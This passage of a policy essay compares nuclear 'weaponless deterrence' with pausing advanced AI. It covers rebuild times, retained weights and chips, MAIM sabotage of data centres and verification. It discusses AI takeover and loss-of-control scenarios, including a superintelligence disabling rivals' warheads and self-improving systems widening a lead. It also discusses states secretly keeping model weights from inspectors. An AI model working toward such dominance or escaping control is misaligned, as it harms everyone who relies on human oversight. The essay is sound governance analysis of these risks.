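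Rebuilding is vulnerable because it depends on a series of steps. An enemy has to find a submarine at sea to stop the missile it carries, but Ford points out that it can stop a state from rebuilding by hitting the warhead plant, the missile store, the port or the transport between them. He calls these "showstopper" targets because losing any one may halt the whole process. Suppose there are ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of surviving an attack. The chance that all ten survive is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. With two independent sites for every step, each step has a 99 per cent chance of surviving, and the chance that all ten survive rises to about 90 per cent.

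Duplication can work, at least in theory. Drell and Jeanloz thought that modern tunnelling made it practical to bury and disperse the plants. But the surviving sites must still be able to work together, and Ford feared that a country might end up with intact parts cut off from one another in separate caverns. According to Ford (2010), in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, American reforms since the Cold War have instead mainly shrunk and consolidated the weapons complex. He doubts that legislatures would keep paying for a larger one in a world without nuclear weapons.

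Inspection makes protection harder because, like the openness Rhodes wants, it shows an enemy where to aim. Mazarr admitted he could not see how to resolve this conflict between verification and survival. Missile defences could protect the plants, as Schell hoped, but a violator might also have them and use them to stop the few weapons its victim managed to rebuild. Harald Müller, a German disarmament scholar, suggested keeping each country's defences too small to stop the combined missiles of the others. That would help if the others could be relied on to rearm together.

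An attacker could strike even before building its first bomb, because accurate conventional missiles could destroy many of the plants. Ford began his study with considerable interest in weaponless deterrence and finished it "a bit less optimistic". He came to think the capacity to rebuild was most useful for persuading governments to accept smaller arsenals, which would leave them with some finished weapons while the plants started up.

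### Whether latency deters

These are mostly arguments about a world that has never existed, but many states have had the means to build a bomb without building one. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) presents a dataset of 31 countries that were able to build nuclear weapons at some point between 1939 and 2012. Only ten countries have ever built them. Political scientists have since used such data to ask whether this latent capability makes a country safer.

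Mehta and Whitlark (2017) concluded in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They defined latency as having plants to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and examined how it related to a range of military and bargaining outcomes. Latency could prompt a rival to attack before a country builds nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 to stop either country from getting the bomb.

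Such comparisons are hard to interpret because countries with dangerous enemies have more reason to build these plants, so latency may appear to cause attacks that would have happened anyway. In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) tries to address this by examining how first becoming latent affects four outcomes: fatal military disputes, international crises, other countries' foreign policy preferences and deployments of American troops. The results are more favourable. He argues in the book that latency strengthens deterrence and brings influence, but also provokes conflict and arms races.

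Both studies find that latency can attract trouble, but they disagree about whether it also deters. Part of the explanation may be that averaging across very different countries hides the difference between two kinds of programme. In a May 2025 talk summarised in NSI's *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann said that states with restrained programmes tend to gain diplomatic and strategic benefits, while states pursuing weapons face opposition and sometimes preventive strikes. With only 31 countries, though, it is difficult to separate the effect of restraint from the effects of other differences between countries such as Japan and Iran.

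Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, gives three conditions for success. A country must be able to make bomb material, persuade others that it is not bent on arming, and face stakes high enough to make its threats believable. He thinks Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are best placed to meet these conditions. The second condition fits badly with weaponless deterrence, because a state must convince others that it would build the bomb only if attacked, while Schell's factories would always be ready to build it.

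### Iran

Iran met the first condition but not the second. In 2015 it agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Mehta and Whitlark expected its remaining latency to harm its economy and security more than it helped them. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later went well beyond the limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far from the 90 per cent usual in weapons. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a bomb.

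Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killing its nuclear scientists on 13 June 2025. On 22 June American forces struck the plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. If Iran had hoped that being close to a bomb would deter such an attack, it was wrong. As Schelling had feared, its enemies reasoned that they should attack a capacity they might soon be unable to destroy.

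The attack is also a warning about buried plants. The Americans dropped a dozen of their largest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow, which is inside a mountain. Yet destroying plants did not account for the enriched uranium, which the Agency's inspectors could no longer check after the attacks. In the formula's terms, the bombing lengthened Iran's rebuild time, but probably also everyone else's detection delay. The diplomatic damage continued into 2026. *Disarmament by Replacement* (Williams, 2026) reports that the spring conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to reach consensus, ostensibly over language about Iran.

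### Latency in a world of arsenals

Iran is nevertheless a poor model of the states in Schell's plan. The United States has thousands of nuclear warheads and Israel almost certainly has some, while Iran had none and could not have built enough in time to matter. After abolition, an attacker would have no nuclear arsenal. The attacker's other rivals could start rebuilding theirs as soon as it attacked, which nobody needed to do in 2025.

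Existing arsenals can also make latency look more useful than it would be without them. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, hurried to Tokyo to reassure Japan that the alliance would hold. Japan's foreign minister then said that his country was not considering the bomb. Ford treats this as a benefit of Japan's latency, because Washington was eager to keep Japan from building nuclear weapons. But Japan received the protection of an ally with a large arsenal. After abolition, the United States could offer only its army and a promise to rebuild its arsenal. We therefore cannot tell from the existing data whether latency would deter more or less after abolition, since today's arsenals distort the result in both directions.

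South Asia before 1998 comes closer to Schell's case, because two latent rivals faced each other. In 1993 the director of the CIA, James Woolsey, said that India and Pakistan could each assemble nuclear weapons "within a very short period of time". They fought no full-scale war in those years. But India tested its weapons openly on 11 May 1998, although Pakistan could be expected to respond, and Pakistan followed on 28 May. The episode supports Schell's claim that a state that arms first cannot keep its advantage for long, but gives less support to his claim that a government that foresees this will hold back. India had other reasons to test, including China's arsenal and India's own standing in the world, and no abolition treaty restrained it.

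States would also have to agree to dismantle their weapons in the first place. Williams, who directs a nuclear policy programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that states have often given up weapons they no longer needed, such as zeppelins and offensive biological weapons, but have "almost never" given up weapons they still valued. She thinks they might give up nuclear weapons if advanced conventional weapons, synthetic biological agents or some new capability developed by an AI agent could replace them. She warns that governments might find the replacement easier to use and harder to control.

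Williams's route does not depend on anyone's ability to rebuild, so it is an alternative to weaponless deterrence. Schell's plan depends on the delay before states can rearm, and a successor weapon that was ready to fire would remove that delay, along with much of the safety he hoped to gain from it. Schell might have replied that the factories would themselves replace the warheads as a deterrent. But a government that still values its warheads would have to believe that factories could deter attack well enough, even in a crisis where they might be months behind.

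## What carries over to advanced AI

A country that paused its work on advanced AI would be in much the same position as a nuclear power that had dismantled its warheads, because it would still know how to start again. No published work appears to apply Schell's argument to this case by name. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, several of them about the plans of 1946, and does not mention Schell. Any implications for AI drawn from his argument are therefore inferences.

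Sceptics of an AI pause, like Schell, start from the fact that knowledge can't be erased once it has spread. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company pointed out that rival systems already had the same vulnerability. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* cites this as evidence that such knowledge "cannot be uninvented", and concludes that governments should control the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop it. Schell thought the same knowledge would let everyone else respond if one country cheated. It is an open question whether a response to cheating on AI would come soon enough to matter.

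When Patel asked Rhodes about AI on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Rhodes agreed that it should be surrounded with laws, which he said had had some success with nuclear weapons. He thought people had no idea what was coming, but he did not extend his own scheme to AI.

### Three levels of retained capacity

How fast a country could restart depends on what it kept. If it trained a powerful model but didn't release it, engineers could load the stored weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, onto chips within hours. This is like Rhodes's first step, in which the warhead is kept in a building beside the silo. Both are forms of de-alerting, because the weapon still exists.

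If the country deleted the weights but kept its chips and methods, it would have to train the model again, which would take weeks or months. This comes closest to Schell's plan, in which the warheads are gone but the factories remain. If it dismantled the chips too, restarting would take years unless it could buy new ones. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that it might not be able to, because the most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML produces about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and depends on optics that only Zeiss can make. Centrifuges for enriching uranium have no such bottleneck, since each part usually has a Western, a Chinese and a Russian supplier.

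Only the second and third levels resemble weaponless deterrence. Even at those levels, deleting weights would not make anyone start from scratch, because companies have published the weights of some strong models and anyone can keep a copy. *AI breakout time* puts these models six to eight months behind the leading private ones. Deletion would slow the followers as well as the leaders, though, because many followers improve their models by training on the leaders' output.

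### How better methods shorten the rebuild time

Suppose a forbidden system takes 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and a country has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and training takes about 145 days. If someone then finds a method that needs a third as many operations, training takes about 48 days.

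Suppose also that other countries need 60 days to discover the run and another 30 to decide to start their own with the same number of chips.

| Who has the better method | Violator finishes | Others find out | Others finish | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 145 | Day 60 | Day 235 | 90 days |
| Everybody | Day 48 | Day 60 | Day 138 | 90 days |
| Only the violator | Day 48 | Day 60 | Day 235 | 187 days |

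The lead is the same in the first two rows because equal rebuild times cancel out. But in the first row the others have 85 days to stop the violator, while in the second they find out 12 days too late. The third row is the most worrying because a training method is easier to keep secret than a plutonium plant. Preparing data and testing the model would add time in every case.

Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute (processing power) needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a threefold gain took roughly a year. The pace may have risen since then because, as *AI breakout time* points out, existing models now help researchers build their successors.

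An agreement that forbade systems above a fixed level of ability would therefore give less protection each year. If training efficiency triples annually, a training run that takes 145 days when governments sign the agreement would take 48 days a year later and 16 days the year after that. To keep the rebuild time at 145 days, governments would have to remove two-thirds of the remaining chips every year or stop the research that reduces the compute needed for training. If the agreement instead set a fixed cap on training compute, a company could legally build a system after one year that would have needed three times the permitted compute at the start.

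*AI breakout time* proposes to fix the time instead. It follows the example of the 2015 agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb. Supervisors would limit AI to a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research without people or helping someone release a new virus. The extra time allows for error, so that the real figure is at least a year. Supervisors could permit a stronger model if they also allowed fewer chips. If a more efficient method leaked, supervisors could lower the limit and order companies to destroy their best models.

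This is the closest thing in AI proposals to Schell's rebuild time, but the extra years are meant to help the authorities catch a violator. The plan doesn't rely on anyone else's ability to rebuild, so it has Rhodes's longer delivery time without Schell's deterrent. It would also be hard to carry out, since each leak could cause companies to lose models they were already selling.

### What a violator would have to fear

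In Schell's plan a violator gains nothing because its rivals rearm and restore the stalemate. The equivalent for AI is a resumed race, which would deter a violator only if coming second still counted for something. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work as well as people, and compares it with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike becomes worthwhile when the prize is larger than

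*V\* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π*

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the cost of trying. Let I be 1 and D be 100. If the strike has a 10 per cent chance of disarming the enemy, the prize must exceed 910. If the chance is 90 per cent, a prize of just over 12 is enough.

In the model of the AI race, by contrast, the winner dominates completely and the loser has no second strike, so a country gains no safety by waiting. If that assumption is right, a country cannot deter a rival by threatening to restart its own programme, because the rival will already have won.

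The assumption of complete dominance is open to doubt. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the size of a lead matters, and that there is no point at which being a week ahead brings supremacy. He also thinks that even an early superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything, would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon before its rivals noticed. Dozens of warheads might survive. The loser could then retaliate with those warheads, and its idle data centres would add little to that threat. An AI version of weaponless deterrence might therefore work only if countries kept the nuclear weapons that Schell wanted to abolish.

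A violator might also hold back because it feared losing control of the system it built. This fear doesn't depend on rivals or on a capacity to rebuild, but it restrains only governments that believe the danger is real. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* points out that the danger of nuclear weapons can be explained in one sentence about a city vanishing, while the danger of superintelligence is abstract and hard to demonstrate until it is too late. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's methods lead to superintelligence.

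### Sabotage as the deterrent

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed a more immediate threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would sabotage any rival project that seemed about to achieve dominance. They could begin with cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM does not depend on a second strike because it is pre-emption, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

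MAIM does not rely on latent capacity either. A country with hardly any AI industry could take part, and Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to do so, since it cannot otherwise compete. Schell's plan needed every country's factories to survive an attack, whereas MAIM works only if data centres remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect data centres in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation. Delaney writes that supporters of MAIM might want, among other things, data centres in remote places and less than the best cybersecurity.

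Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a country which stopped would lose its programme just as if a rival had sabotaged it, so it might risk racing instead. The objection is serious because deterrence fails when holding back is as bad as being punished. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would justify stronger measures against it. Latent capacity suggests a simpler reply, which they do not make. A country that stops can keep its chips, engineers and permitted models and restart if others cheat, an option it would lose if its data centres were bombed. MAIM would probably deter better if a pause left each side with something to lose.

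Other critics doubt that anyone would know when to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human involvement. David Abecassis fears that such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that by most projections it would take months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines. Delaney has the opposite worry, that a country might add chips and enlarge its training runs so gradually that no single step would provoke a response. He puts the chance that MAIM delays AI development by at least six months at about 25 per cent. He gets this figure by multiplying a 70 per cent chance that China expects American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that China would then attack, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States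 would back down.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, thinks it would be easier to deter particular uses of military AI than to deter its development. A state can hardly issue a clear threat about a capability it cannot yet describe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that chips and algorithms will keep improving, which would make even a successful regime temporary, for much the same reason that a fixed threshold weakens. But it adds that deterrence might provide time to solve the technical problems of keeping AI under control.

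### Promises and waiting periods

Some researchers propose reassuring rivals instead of threatening them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They assume the United States might already have this capability, so their proposal does not rely on latent capacity. They explicitly set aside the option of never building such systems.

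But a government intent on domination would make the same promise. It would give up more to be believed, because it has more to gain from avoiding a war until its AI is ready. Ordinary signals of good faith, such as spending money now, are therefore weak evidence. Patell and Guest consider costs that America could recover only by keeping its word more promising. For instance, America might house many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

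This resembles the 1946 plan to spread atomic plants among nations, which would have given each country leverage over the others. But Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States might retake the chips by force, or consider their loss trivial compared with what it could gain. They suggest that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the United States would have to strike two targets at once. They also think complete trust may be unnecessary, because a rival that doubts whether AI can bring such dominance might need only a little reassurance to decide against war.

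The proposals to slow AI down have less to do with deterrence. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Companies that slowed down would still have a great deal of latent capacity, because they would keep their weights, chips and methods, but the request does not depend on using that capacity as a threat.

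In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed legislation that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He also wanted outside testing and a government power to block risky training, though he opposed a general pause. The stronger model would exist throughout the wait and the company could put it to work in hours, so it is capacity of the first kind. The delay gives time to check the model and does not deter anyone. In the example above, a rival with the better method could complete a training run within 60 days.

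Proposals for an outright ban rely on punishment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have governments locate and monitor existing AI chips. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a treaty that would ban large training runs, restrict research and might punish violations with sanctions or by destroying infrastructure. Countries could rebuild with the monitored chips, as Schell wanted, but the penalties are closer to those Baruch proposed.

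### Copies, companies and commercial chips

Unlike a warhead, a model's weights can be copied by anyone with access to them. A country could delete them in front of inspectors and secretly keep a copy. It could then use the forbidden system within hours, while countries that had complied would need months. This is the same problem as a hidden bomb, except that a hidden copy is even harder to detect. The cheating country would still need a large data centre to run many copies of the model, and it could not be sure that its rivals had not kept the weights too.

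Copying can also help the responder. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax, so a country that discovered a violation might steal the new weights instead of training its own model. It could then rebuild in days instead of months, an advantage that Schell's states never had. It would still need enough chips to use the stolen weights, and Delaney doubts that China has them. The violator would also have a strong reason to improve its security beforehand.

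Private companies complicate any threat between governments. Rhodes told Patel that nobody founded a startup to build the atomic bomb, which was a secret government project. Lonergan observes that the target of deterrence may now be a firm, whose interests differ from its government's. But Anthropic's suspension of its models in 2026 suggests that a government can stop a company when it wants to. Patell and Guest add that rivals may treat a company and its government as a single actor anyway. Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power.

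The commercial use of chips makes a pause expensive, but it also solves one of Schell's problems. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* points out that companies did not sell nuclear weapons for profit, whereas a ban on advanced AI would restrict a technology with uses in medicine, science and programming. Ford doubted that legislatures would fund idle warhead plants for decades, but data centres that earned money would not need such funding, because their customers would pay to maintain the capacity to rebuild.

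However, busy data centres are harder to police than idle factories. A company could move chips from serving customers to training a forbidden model without building anything new. Inspectors would have to judge what a legal data centre was doing, a task the Acheson-Lilienthal board thought impossible for atomic plants. According to Hatz, Baker, who studied nuclear verification, is more hopeful about AI, provided that inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

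The best reason for hope is that large data centres are hard to hide. The 100,000 chips in the example would draw roughly 150 megawatts with their servers and cooling, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that such data centres are too large and hot to bury easily. Smaller sites are harder to spot. A violator with 10,000 hidden chips would need about four years for the original run, but only 161 days after two threefold gains in efficiency. Visible data centres reassure a rival in peacetime, but they also invite the kind of attack that Iran suffered, because they are easy targets in a crisis.

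### Growing leads and accidents

The formula for the lead measures how long the others take to match the violator's first system. With nuclear weapons, matching it is usually enough, because a few survivable bombs can deter an enemy that has many more. But an AI system might improve itself during the lead. If it made research five times faster, a 90-day lead would give the violator the equivalent of 450 days of ordinary work. After 90 days, the others would have matched the violator's first system but would be further behind than when they started.

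It is uncertain how far this would go. More research does not immediately produce more chips, and Delaney thinks the gap may never become large if progress is fairly slow or rivals can keep stealing weights. Schell's argument depends on something like this, because it holds if a lead of several months eventually closes but fails if the lead grows faster than anyone can catch up.

The danger of losing control of an AI system fits Schell's argument least well. Deterrence changes what a government chooses to do, and no government would choose such an accident. A violator that trusts its own engineers will not be put off by the risk, and a rival's threat to build a similar system does not make the first one safer. Carrying out the threat would add to the danger. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, the total risk would rise from 10 per cent with the violator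 alone to 19 per cent once one rival responded. Rearming after a nuclear breakout is dangerous too, but the rebuilt bombs are supposed to stay unused, whereas a rebuilt AI system would be dangerous as soon as someone switched it on.
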